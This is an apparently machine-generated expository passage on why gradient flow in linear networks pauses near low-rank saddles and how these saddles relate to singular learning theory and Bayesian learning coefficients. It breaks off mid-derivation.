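# Why the saddles visited by gradient flow are low-rank singular points, and whether this explains the match with Bayesian learning

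## Two accounts of learning simple things first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss, a measure of error on the data, as small as possible. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Networks trained this way tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias.

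Two bodies of theory describe the tendency to learn simple things first. The first, from dynamics, follows the weights during training. In some networks the weights linger near a series of points where the loss is almost flat, and at each point the network computes a slightly more complicated function than at the one before. The second, from Bayesian statistics, does not involve training time. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights, and as observations accumulate, most of that probability moves from simple solutions to complicated ones. Singular learning theory, developed largely by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, provides the measure of simplicity used in the Bayesian account.

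One account describes what a model learns as training time increases, and the other describes what it learns as sample size increases. The simple solutions are often the same in both. Linear networks are the best setting for studying why, because theorists can calculate a good deal in both cases.

### A linear network and its plateaus

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W₁ and then multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂, with no nonlinearity in between. Its output is W₂W₁x, so the network computes a linear function, and the product W₂W₁ is called its end-to-end matrix. A deep linear network has more such layers. In the two-layer case, the parameter-to-function map takes a pair (W₁, W₂) to the product W₂W₁. This map sends many parameter settings to the same function. For example, doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves the output unchanged.

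Suppose the network has to predict an output vector y from x, with squared error as the loss, and suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that someone has transformed them so that their covariance is the identity matrix. Expanding the square then leaves, up to a constant that the weights cannot affect,

L(W₁, W₂) = ½‖W₂W₁ − A‖²,

where A is the average of yxᵀ over the data and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a matrix. Everything the network can learn from the data sits in the target matrix A.

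The singular value decomposition writes A as a sum of modes, A = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the vectors uᵢ are orthonormal, and so are the vᵢ. Each mode links an input pattern vᵢ to an output pattern uᵢ, with a strength given by its singular value sᵢ. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and in a linear network "simple" means low rank.

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights then obey a pair of differential equations:

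dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(A − W₂W₁),  dW₂/dt = (A − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which both right-hand sides are zero, so gradient flow leaves the weights unchanged. Perfect fits are critical points because A − W₂W₁ is zero there. The origin is also a critical point, because both weight matrices are zero there, even though the error is still A.

The origin is a saddle, a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. To see this in the simplest case, let W₁ and W₂ be single numbers a and b, and let the target be a number s > 0. The loss is ½(ab − s)², which is roughly ½s² − s·ab near the origin. It falls when a and b increase together and rises when they move in opposite directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has eigenvalues s and −s here, and a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue is called strict. Near this saddle, da/dt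 ≈ sb and db/dt ≈ sa, so the flow is slow because its speed is proportional to weights that are still tiny. The weights grow exponentially, but they start so small that the loss hardly changes at first.

With more modes there are more saddles. If the singular values are distinct, the end-to-end matrix at any critical point fits some of the modes of A exactly and lacks the rest. The loss is half the sum of the squared singular values of the missing modes. For a target with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the loss is 7 at the origin, 2.5 with the strongest mode fitted, 0.5 with the two strongest, and zero with all three. When training starts from very small weights, the loss stays near 7, drops to about 2.5 and flattens, drops to about 0.5 and flattens again, then goes to zero.

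Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the curve for initial weights aligned with the modes of A. Each mode then follows its own S-shaped (logistic) curve, independently of the others, on a timescale inversely proportional to s. They compared these curves with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with a 1,000-feature description generated from a branching tree. Networks started from small random weights followed the formula reasonably well. So did a network with a nonlinear activation function, though Saxe et al. warn that the nonlinear match probably depends on the problem.

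This pattern, in which training pauses near one saddle after another with a fast drop in the loss between pauses, is called saddle-to-saddle learning, a phrase from *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* by Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021). In one of their runs, a four-layer linear network trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 showed three plateaus, which they matched to three saddles. The plateaus appear only when the initial weights are small. With large initial weights, a wide network starts close to a perfect fit and far from any saddle. Jacot and colleagues proved the first step, from the origin to a saddle of rank one, and conjectured the rest. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), later work settled particular cases, but there was still no proof covering all of training, especially for deeper networks.

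Low rank is the linear case of a more general notion of simplicity. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, define a simple function as one that the architecture can express with few hidden units. That means few kinks for a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through), few kernels for a convolutional network, and few attention heads for an attention model. They show that a critical point of a narrow network reappears as a set of critical points in every wider one, and that under mild conditions these are saddles unless they already fit the data as well as possible.

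### A learner that moves with sample size

The Bayesian learner uses the same network. We assume the outputs are W₂W₁x plus Gaussian noise of unit variance, so the loss above is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the weights, averaged over observations. We write w for all the weights and Lₙ(w) for this average over n actual observations.

The learner starts with a prior φ(w), a probability density over weights. After n observations, Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), so the sample size multiplies the loss. If two weight settings have equal prior density and their losses differ by 0.1, the posterior density of the lower-loss setting is higher by a factor of e, about 2.7, after 10 observations and by a factor of e¹⁰ after 100.

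The integral of φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)) over all weights is the probability of the data under the model as a whole. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of this integral. A region's free energy is defined the same way, with the integral taken only over that region, and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior.

Two things make the integral large: low loss, and plenty of prior volume at low loss. Singular learning theory measures the second. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all weights whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

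V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the result, which rests on a theorem from algebraic geometry about untangling singularities. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so near-optimal weights are plentiful, and this is the Bayesian sense of "simple". Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, offer a reading in bits: when m = 1, λ is the number of additional bits it takes to specify the weights if one wants to halve an already small error. They also apply the definition in a small ball around one local minimum, which gives the local learning coefficient of that minimum.

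In a regular model, one setting of the d weights is best, and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. The set of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is then an ellipsoid with radius of order √ε. Its volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Linear networks are not regular, because curves and surfaces of weights compute the same function. Statisticians call such models singular.

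Watanabe's free energy formula connects volume to data:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where w₀ is an optimal setting. A rough argument shows where the terms come from. After n observations the learner cannot reliably tell apart weights whose expected losses differ by less than about 1/n. The integral is therefore about exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n), and V(1/n) is of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula. The full theorem needs more, including an analytic loss and a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio.

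### Three volumes worked out

A model with a single weight w between −1 and 1 and excess loss w² is a regular case with d = 1. The weights with w² ≤ ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Now take two weights on the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, with excess loss (ab)². The loss is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. For each value of a, the allowed values of b satisfy |b| ≤ √ε/|a|, cut off at 1 by the edge of the square. Adding up over a gives an area of

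4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε).

The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two weights has λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22. For the ordinary bowl a² + b², the corresponding region is a disc of area about 0.0003, which is about 700 times smaller.

The same values follow from a rule that Watanabe (2024) gives in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* for losses that are products of even powers. With a flat prior, each variable with power 2k contributes a candidate 1/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and the number of variables that reach it is m. In a²b² both variables contribute 1/2, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The logarithm comes only from the point where the axes cross, because near any other point on them only one factor vanishes and m is 1. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) establishes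 that the value for the whole space is the minimum of the values at its points. When two points tie on λ, the one with the larger m counts as lower, because a larger m means more volume.

For the remaining case, shift the target away from zero and take (ab − s)² on the same square, with s between 0 and 1. The optimal set is now the hyperbola ab = s, two smooth branches with no crossing. The condition |ab − s| ≤ √ε cuts out a thin strip along each branch, and for small ε the total area is close to

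4√ε·log(1/s).

Here λ = 1/2 again, but m = 1 because the logarithm depends on s and not on ε. With s = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, the area is about 0.028, about an eighth of the area for the crossing axes. As s shrinks towards zero, the factor log(1/s) grows without bound. Once √ε exceeds s, the strips include the axes, and a weak mode is hard to tell from no mode at that tolerance.

Both two-weight losses belong to the one-number network from before (the factor ½ affects neither λ nor m). The loss (ab)² is for data with no signal, and (ab − s)² is for data with one mode. In this network λ is the same for both losses and only the multiplicity m differs, but for larger matrices λ also changes with the rank of the target. The origin is a minimum of (ab)², but in (ab − s)² it is the saddle near which training pauses. Points right beside this saddle have lower loss, so the volume that defines λ does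 not shrink to zero there. The ordinary learning coefficient is therefore undefined at the saddles that the dynamical account is about.

### Loss against complexity

The formula becomes an account of learning in stages when it is applied to separate regions of weights within one model. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, do this by writing the free energy of a region α as roughly

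nL_α + λ_α log n + c_α,

where L_α is the lowest loss in the region, λ_α is the learning coefficient at the point that attains it, and c_α collects the influence of the prior and the slower terms, including the one with the multiplicity.

Suppose α has higher loss and a smaller coefficient than β. The loss term grows in proportion to n, and the complexity term only as log n. With few observations, α's smaller coefficient can outweigh its worse fit, in which case most of the posterior lies in α. With enough observations, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity, and the posterior moves to β. If we ignore the constants, the two free energies cross where n/log n = (λ_β − λ_α)/(L_α − L_β). The switch therefore happens at a smaller n if β fits much better, and at a larger n if β is much more complex. If β has a smaller coefficient and a smaller constant as well as lower loss,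 the free energies never cross and the posterior favors β from the start.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a small nonlinear network that maps six inputs through two hidden dimensions and arranges their weight vectors as polygons. The pentagon has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Ignoring constants, the predicted crossing is at about 445 observations. Including an estimate of the prior's contribution moves it to 601. When they sampled the posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 observations, which is good agreement for a formula that holds strictly only as n goes to infinity. The difference between the two predictions shows that constants treated as negligible can shift a crossing substantially at realistic sample sizes.

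*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of data compression. It treats learning as writing the shortest two-part message, where one part encodes the hypothesis and the other encodes the data given the hypothesis. Including a complicated feature shortens the whole message only once there are enough data for it to shorten the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

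### Same places, same order, same cause?

It is easy to run together three claims about how the two accounts relate, and the evidence for them is quite different.

One claim is that gradient flow pauses near the same low-rank or few-feature weights around which the posterior concentrates. Chen and colleagues found the same polygons in both the flow and the posterior, and wrote that "This is not a coincidence", since singularities of the loss shape the posterior and critical points shape the flow. In a linear network this is a question about geometry, and theorists can settle much of it by proof once they decide what should replace λ at a saddle.

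Another claim is that training and the posterior visit those places in the same order. The dynamical order is the order in which modes appear as training time increases, and the Bayesian order is the order in which they appear as sample size grows. These orders could differ even if the places are the same. Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition need not be related, and in their results the transition from pentagon to hexagon appears clearly in the posterior but was never observed in training. They make the weaker conjecture that the transitions seen in training have Bayesian counterparts.

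The last claim is that gradient flow and Bayesian learning learn modes in the same order because they pass through the same singular points. This causal claim is the hardest to establish, because both orders could instead depend on the size of the singular values, without the singular geometry playing any role. In the whitened linear network, a mode with singular value s grows at a rate proportional to s, and fitting it lowers the loss by ½s². Gradient flow therefore learns a strong mode sooner, and in Bayesian learning the mode's reduction in loss outweighs its added complexity at a smaller sample size.

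Another reason for doubt is that gradient flow depends on the coordinates used for the weights, but the learning coefficient does not. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the coefficient's invariance under any smooth analytic change of variables. For example, rescaling one weight relative to another changes the direction of steepest descent but leaves λ and m unchanged. λ and m therefore cannot by themselves determine the path that gradient flow takes.

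Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the link between the two staircases, falling loss and rising complexity, as an open problem and proposes starting with the deep linear network. But whitened inputs alone are a weak test, because a single number, s, then determines both the speed of learning and the gain in fit. Distinguishing shared geometry from shared dependence on s requires models in which the speed and the gain can vary independently.

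## Why every non-optimal critical point is a singular point

In a linear network, a short calculation shows that the parameter-to-function map is degenerate wherever gradient flow can stall before reaching the best fit. The same degeneracy distinguishes a singular statistical model from a regular one.

### The chain-rule argument

Let θ be the pair of weight matrices (W₁, W₂), and let μ(θ) = W₂W₁ be the parameter-to-function map. With squared error and whitened inputs, the loss as a function of the end-to-end matrix W is ℓ(W) = ½‖W − A‖². The loss on the weights is then L(θ) = ℓ(μ(θ)), where ℓ is convex and μ is not one-to-one.

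The derivative of μ at θ, written Dμ(θ), is the linear map that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting first-order change in the end-to-end matrix. It is onto if every first-order change in the matrix comes from some change in the weights. The chain rule gives

∇L(θ) = Dμ(θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(W), with W = μ(θ).

At a critical point the left-hand side is zero. If Dμ(θ) is onto, its transpose sends only the zero matrix to zero, so ∇ℓ(W) = 0. Because ℓ is convex, W then minimizes ℓ, so the critical point is optimal. Dμ(θ) therefore cannot be onto at a non-optimal critical point. We call the weights θ singular when Dμ(θ) has less than its maximal rank.

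The argument works at any depth and for any differentiable convex loss. *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) shows that differentiability is necessary by giving a convex loss with a kink for which even a two-layer linear network has a non-optimal local minimum.

The argument also needs a wide enough network. A network with M outputs and N inputs can compute every M × N matrix if its hidden layer has at least min(M, N) units. A narrower network can compute only matrices whose rank is at most its width, and its derivative is never onto the space of all matrices. For example, with a single hidden unit and a 2 × 2 target with singular values 2 and 1, weights that fit only the weaker mode form a critical point with loss 2, although a loss of 0.5 is possible. This critical point is not singular, because the derivative has rank 3 there, as it does at every other setting of the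 weights with a nonzero product.

*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) calls a critical point pure if it comes from the shape of the set of functions the network can compute, and spurious if it comes from the way the weights parametrize that set. In a wide enough linear network with a convex loss, every non-optimal critical point is spurious. Narrow networks can have several local minima. Trager and colleagues fitted rank-one 3 × 3 matrices to random targets under 2,000 randomly distorted versions of squared distance, and about 70% of these problems had more than one local minimum. Ordinary squared error, however, has no suboptimal local minima even in narrow networks.

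### Which changes the weights cannot make

The product rule gives the derivative explicitly. If the weights change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the first-order change in the product is

Dμ(θ)(Δ₁, Δ₂) = Δ₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the ranks of W₁ and W₂. The term Δ₂W₁ can be any M × N matrix whose rows lie in the row space of W₁, and these matrices form a space of dimension M·r₁. The term W₂Δ₁ can be any matrix whose columns lie in the column space of W₂, a space of dimension N·r₂. The two spaces overlap in dimension r₁r₂. Therefore

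rank Dμ(θ) = M·r₁ + N·r₂ − r₁r₂ = MN − (M − r₂)(N − r₁).

Trager and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for any number of layers. With two layers, the derivative is onto exactly when r₂ = M or r₁ = N. Otherwise, (M − r₂)(N − r₁) independent directions are missing from its image. These directions would link an input pattern that W₁ discards to an output pattern that W₂ cannot produce. Creating such a link requires changing both matrices, so its strength is a product of two small changes and has no first-order term.

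The equations for a critical point fit this description exactly. Setting the right-hand sides of gradient flow to zero gives

W₂ᵀ(A − W₂W₁) = 0 and (A − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ = 0.

By the first equation, the columns of the remaining error are orthogonal to every output of W₂. By the second, W₁ maps every input pattern in the error to zero. The whole error therefore lies in the missing directions. If q modes of the target are still unlearned, then M − r₂ and N − r₁ are both at least q, so at least q² directions are missing. For a 3 × 3 target with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the derivative has rank 0 at the origin, 5 with one mode fitted, 8 with two and 9 at a perfect fit.

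The Fisher information matrix provides the connection with Bayesian statistics. It measures how strongly the data distribution responds to small changes in the weights. With Gaussian noise of unit variance and whitened inputs, it equals Dμ(θ)ᵀDμ(θ), so it has the same rank as the derivative Dμ(θ). A model is singular if this matrix is not invertible at some θ.

Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) reviewed how singular points affect networks with hidden layers. At these points, the maximum-likelihood estimate does not have a Gaussian distribution, even in the limit of unlimited data, and standard criteria for comparing models, such as AIC and BIC, are not valid. Gradient descent also slows down or reaches a plateau at the same points.

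However, a degenerate Fisher matrix does not by itself distinguish the saddles, because the matrix is singular at every setting of the weights. A wide enough linear network has H(M + N) weights, where H is the hidden width, and this always exceeds MN, the largest rank the matrix can have. For most settings of the weights, the rank equals MN, and the nearby weights that compute the same function form a smooth surface. With squared error, the loss around a perfect fit of this kind rises quadratically in the MN directions that leave the surface. This description can fail only where the rank falls below MN, which happens at every non-optimal critical point.

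### Each critical point keeps some modes and drops the rest

The critical-point equations also determine which functions the network can compute at a critical point. Let P = W₂W₁ be the fitted part and G = A − P the error. Multiplying each equation by the other weight matrix gives PᵀG = 0 and GPᵀ = 0, so the output patterns of P are orthogonal to those of G, and so are the input patterns. The modes of P and G together therefore form a singular value decomposition of A. If the nonzero singular values of A are distinct, its modes are unique up to sign, so each mode belongs either entirely to P, meaning the network has learned it completely, or entirely to G, meaning the network has not learned it at all.

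Every combination of modes gives a critical function if there are enough hidden units. One hidden unit with incoming weights √s·vᵀ and outgoing weights √s·u produces a mode with singular value s, and unused units have zero weights. A target with k distinct nonzero singular values therefore has 2^k critical functions, of which one is optimal. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) proves this description for linear networks of any depth, assuming a full-rank target with distinct singular values. If two singular values are equal, their modes can be rotated into each other, so the critical functions form continuous families.

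There can be fewer loss values than functions. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) adds the condition that no two subsets of modes have the same sum of squared singular values. A target with singular values 5, 4 and 3 violates this condition, because the loss is 12.5 whether the network fits only the strongest mode or only the other two.

For the target with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the eight critical functions are these:

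| Singular values of the fitted modes | Loss | Rank of the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | 9 |

When training starts from very small weights, it passes near critical points with only four losses, 7, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The weight matrices have the same ranks for all three rank-one functions, and the derivative of the map from weights to functions also has the same rank, so the map's degeneracy doesn't explain why training learns the strongest mode first.

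The difference between them comes from the loss. Trager and colleagues count the independent directions in which the loss curves downward while the end-to-end matrix keeps its rank. The count equals the number of pairs of a fitted mode and a stronger missing mode. It is zero for the function that fits the mode with singular value 3, one for the mode with singular value 2, and two for the mode with singular value 1. In each such direction, the network turns a fitted mode towards a stronger missing one without becoming more complex.

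The singular geometry can explain why gradient flow and Bayesian learning both use rank-one solutions, but which rank-one solution they use depends on the singular values.

### The 2 × 2 case

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is small enough to work out in full. We choose coordinates in which the target is diagonal, with entries 2 and 1.

If the product is zero, the error is the target itself, which is invertible. The critical-point equations then imply that both weight matrices are zero, so the origin is the only critical point where the network computes the zero function. The loss there is 2.5, and the derivative has rank 0.

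If the network fits only the stronger mode, the error is in the lower-right entry. The equations then force the second row of W₂ and the second column of W₁ to be zero, so W₂ has rows (p, q) and (0, 0), and W₁ has rows (r, 0) and (t, 0), with pr + qt = 2. These weights form a three-dimensional set with loss 0.5. The derivative has rank 3 throughout this set, and the one direction it misses is the lower-right entry, where the error is.

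A small change to the weights can still reduce this error at second order. If we replace the second row of W₂ with ε(−t, r) and the second column of W₁ with ε(−q, p), for small ε, the off-diagonal entries of the product stay at zero and the lower-right entry becomes ε²(pr + qt) = 2ε². The loss falls from ½ to ½(1 − 2ε²)², a decrease of about 2ε². The Hessian therefore has a negative eigenvalue, and the critical point is a strict saddle.

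Fitting only the weaker mode gives a similar three-dimensional set with loss 2. Its points have the same kind of downward direction, and a second that rotates the weaker mode towards the stronger one. The remaining critical points are the perfect fits, where both weight matrices are invertible and the derivative is onto.

### A low-rank function is not enough

The converse of the main result is false. If W₂ = 0 and W₁ = I in the same 2 × 2 network, the product is zero, as at the origin, but W₁ has full rank and the derivative is onto. Under gradient flow, W₂ initially changes at rate A, so there is no initial plateau. So whether training stalls depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute.

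A singular point need not be critical either. Let W₂ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0, and let W₁ be diagonal with entries 0 and 1. The product is again zero, and the derivative has rank 3 because every entry of the product except the lower-left one can change to first order. The error lies on the diagonal, so the gradient is not zero.

The first counterexample also explains why non-optimal critical points are saddles. If we shrink W₁ from I to εI and keep W₂ = 0, the loss is the same as at the origin but the gradient is not zero, so a small step can either raise or lower the loss. Since ε can be as small as we like, points of both higher and lower loss lie arbitrarily close to the origin, which makes it a saddle.

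Trager and colleagues show that this construction always works when the product's rank is below the maximum the network allows and ∇ℓ is not zero. Near such a critical point, there are weights with the same product that are not critical. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) similarly concludes that, for any differentiable loss whose critical points are all global minima, writing the matrix as a product of layers adds only saddles.

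For squared error, Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that a two-layer linear network has no suboptimal local minima, under some conditions on the data and the layer widths, and conjectured the same for deeper networks. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), Kawaguchi proved the conjecture for any depth and widths, assuming full-rank data matrices and distinct eigenvalues. He also proved that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle, and that in two-layer networks every saddle is strict.

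### Strata come from the architecture, critical points from the data

The rank of the derivative depends on the ranks of the weight matrices but not on the target A, so we can divide the weights into rank strata before seeing any data. The target determines which points in the singular strata are critical.

The smallest example that shows the difference has one output, one hidden unit and two inputs. Let the second-layer weight be a and the first-layer weights (b, c), so that the product is (ab, ac). The product is zero if a = 0, which describes a plane, or if b = c = 0, which describes a line that crosses the plane at the origin. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, divide this set into three strata: the origin, the rest of the line and the rest of the plane. The derivative of the product has rank 0 at the origin, 2 on the rest of the line and 1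 on the rest of the plane.

Now let the target be (s, 0) with s > 0. Among the weights with zero product, the critical points are those with a = 0 and b = 0, which form a single line inside the plane. If the target changes to (0, s), the critical line becomes a = 0, c = 0. The critical line therefore depends on the data, but the plane containing it does not.

The fibre of a matrix is the set of all weights whose product is that matrix. For deeper networks, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya record the rank of every product of consecutive weight matrices and group the weights in a fibre by this list of ranks. Each group is a smooth manifold. One group lies in the closure of another, meaning that every point of the first has points of the second arbitrarily close to it, exactly when none of the first group's ranks is larger than the corresponding rank of the second.

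Half of this theorem is easy because a very small change in a matrix can raise its rank but cannot lower it. The harder half is to show that a path of small steps exists whenever the ranks permit one. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya construct this path with "barcodes", diagrams in which each bar shows the layer where an independent direction of signal first appears and the last layer it reaches. Each step joins two bars, or swaps their endpoints so that one becomes longer. Every fibre also has a lowest stratum, which lies in the closure of every other stratum. In this lowest stratum, every product of consecutive weight matrices has the same rank as the end-to-end matrix.

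In the 2 × 2 network, the fibre of the zero matrix has six strata:

| Ranks of W₂ and W₁ | Dimension | Rank of the derivative | Targets for which the stratum contains critical points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | all |
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 2 | rank at most one |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 2 | rank at most one |
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 3 | rank at most one |
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 4 | zero only |
| 0 and 2 | 4 | 4 | zero only |

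The first three columns depend only on the architecture. The strata where the derivative is onto have dimension 4. The largest stratum has dimension 5, and the derivative is not onto there. Its loss of rank there lets the weights move in one more direction without changing the function. The same happens in a larger example from Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, where a 5 × 6 matrix times a 6 × 4 matrix gives a product of rank one. This fibre has 17 strata in a 54-dimensional weight space. The largest has dimension 35, and the derivative there has rank 19 out of a possible 20.

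The extra dimensions matter to a Bayesian learner because they add to the volume of weights that compute nearly the same function. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, study fibres by changing the basis in every layer, including the input and output. Two weight settings belong to the same class if such a change turns one into the other, and the number of classes is finite for given layer widths. They calculate the codimension of each fibre, which is the number of weights minus the dimension of the fibre's largest part. For the fibre of the zero matrix, the codimension stays the same when the layer widths are reordered, even though reordering can change the number of weights. They also show that the learning coefficient for a given target is half the codimension of its fibre.

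### Depth makes some saddles flatter

A three-layer network with one unit per layer has weights a, b and c and loss ½(abc − s)², with s > 0. The product abc is zero on the three coordinate planes. If exactly one weight is zero, the derivative of abc with respect to that weight is the product of the other two, which is nonzero, so the point is neither singular nor critical. If two or three weights are zero, all three derivatives of abc are zero, so the point is both singular and critical.

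These critical points all compute the zero function, but they are not equally flat. Near a point with a = b = 0 and c ≠ 0, the loss is approximately ½s² − sc·ab. This is the saddle of the one-number network with its curvature multiplied by c, and it is strict. Near the origin, the loss is approximately ½s² − s·abc. All second derivatives are zero there, but some points arbitrarily close to the origin have lower loss, so the origin is a non-strict saddle, meaning one whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

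Achour and colleagues give a complete test for whether a saddle is strict in deep linear networks with squared error. A critical point whose end-to-end matrix has rank r, below the largest rank the network allows, is a strict saddle if it leaves out a mode stronger than one it keeps. If it keeps the r strongest modes, whether it is strict depends on the ranks of partial products of the weight matrices. It is non-strict when at least three weight matrices have rank exactly r. With three or more layers, both strict and non-strict saddles exist for every such r.

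They also compared the two types in five-layer linear networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Each run started away from the saddle by about 10% of the saddle's norm. Training usually left the strict saddles quickly but spent many epochs (passes through the data) near the non-strict ones. Two saddles that compute functions of the same rank can thus produce plateaus of very different lengths.

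### Narrow networks inside wide ones

In a nonlinear network, the number of hidden units plays the role that rank plays in a linear network. Part of the chain-rule argument still applies if we treat the list of outputs on the training examples as the function. Suppose the loss is convex in these outputs and the network can produce any list of them. Trager and colleagues point out that every critical point that is not a global minimum is then spurious, so the derivative from weights to outputs cannot be onto there. If there are fewer weights than outputs, the derivative is never onto, so the argument is uninformative. It also doesn't yield a list of critical functions like the one for linear networks.

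However, we can construct some critical points directly. We take a layer whose output is the sum of vᵢφ(x; uᵢ) over its units, where unit i has incoming weight vector uᵢ, outgoing weight vᵢ and response φ. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) proved that every critical point of a network with H − 1 hidden units yields many critical points of the network with H units. These form lines in weight space, which can cause plateaus in training.

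One construction starts from a network at a critical point and adds a copy of an existing unit. The copy has the same incoming weights u as the original, and the two units split the original's outgoing weight v, with γv going to the copy and (1 − γ)v staying with the original. The network's output does not change. The gradients for the two outgoing weights both equal the old gradient for v, and the gradients for the incoming weights are γ and 1 − γ times the old gradient for u. The old gradients are zero, so the new network is at a critical point for every value of γ, and varying γ traces out a line of critical points.

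The other construction adds a unit whose outgoing weight is zero and whose incoming weights make its response zero on every input. The gradient for the outgoing weight is proportional to the response, and the gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weight, so both gradients are zero.

Zhang and colleagues extend these constructions to convolutional kernels and attention heads and add two more. If φ scales in proportion to u, as it does for ReLU units, the new unit can be a rescaled copy of an existing unit. If φ is linear in u, the new unit can be a linear combination of existing units. In a linear network, this gives the low-rank saddles. In their experiments, training passed near saddles with zero units, rescaled copies or linear combinations, but not near saddles that need exact copies.

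Redundant units also make the parametrization singular. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that the functions computed by two-layer tanh networks without redundant units form a smooth manifold with as many dimensions as there are weights. Moving the weights of such a network in any direction changes its function at first order. When a unit is copied, changing γ leaves the function the same, so the derivative loses rank. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes the singular weights of shallow networks more generally as a finite union of strata, much like the rank strata of a linear network.

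Whether these points are saddles depends on the data and the activation function. Let e(x) be the derivative of the loss with respect to a single output at input x. If a tanh unit's weights are all zero, giving it a small outgoing weight v and small incoming weights u changes the output by about v(u·x). This changes the loss by about v times the average of e(x)(u·x). Reversing the sign of v reverses the sign of this change, so the point is a strict saddle unless the average is zero for every u.

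ReLU units behave differently, because a unit whose input is strictly below zero on all the training data stays inactive after any small change in the parameters. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) proves that adding such units to a narrower network at a minimum gives a minimum of the wider network, where the loss is flat in all the new weights.

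For a copied unit with a smooth response, move the incoming weights of the original by γδ and those of the copy by −(1 − γ)δ, where δ is a small vector. The first-order effects cancel, and the change in the loss is approximately

½γ(1 − γ)·δᵀBδ,

where B is v times the average of e(x)φ″(x; u), and φ″ is the matrix of second derivatives of the response with respect to u. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, some δ lowers the loss for every γ other than 0 and 1, and the point is a saddle. If all the eigenvalues are positive, this move lowers the loss only when γ is below 0 or above 1. For γ between 0 and 1 the point can be a true local minimum, at which gradient flow can stop for good. In a linear network wide enough to fit the target, a suboptimal low-rank solution is always a saddle.

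## How gradient flow passes from one rank to the next

In a two-layer linear network wide enough to fit its target, every suboptimal critical point is a strict saddle, so gradient flow from random weights almost never ends at one. It can still slow down near a saddle. We can see how long the slowdown lasts by looking at a single mode.

### A single mode

Take the one-number network again, with weights a and b and target s > 0. Gradient flow gives

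da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

If we multiply the first equation by a and the second by b, the right-hand sides become equal, so a² − b² never changes. For weight matrices, the conserved quantity is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, and the weights are balanced when it is zero. Here this means that a and b have the same size. Suppose both start at the same small positive value. The product w = ab then equals both a² and b², and the product rule gives

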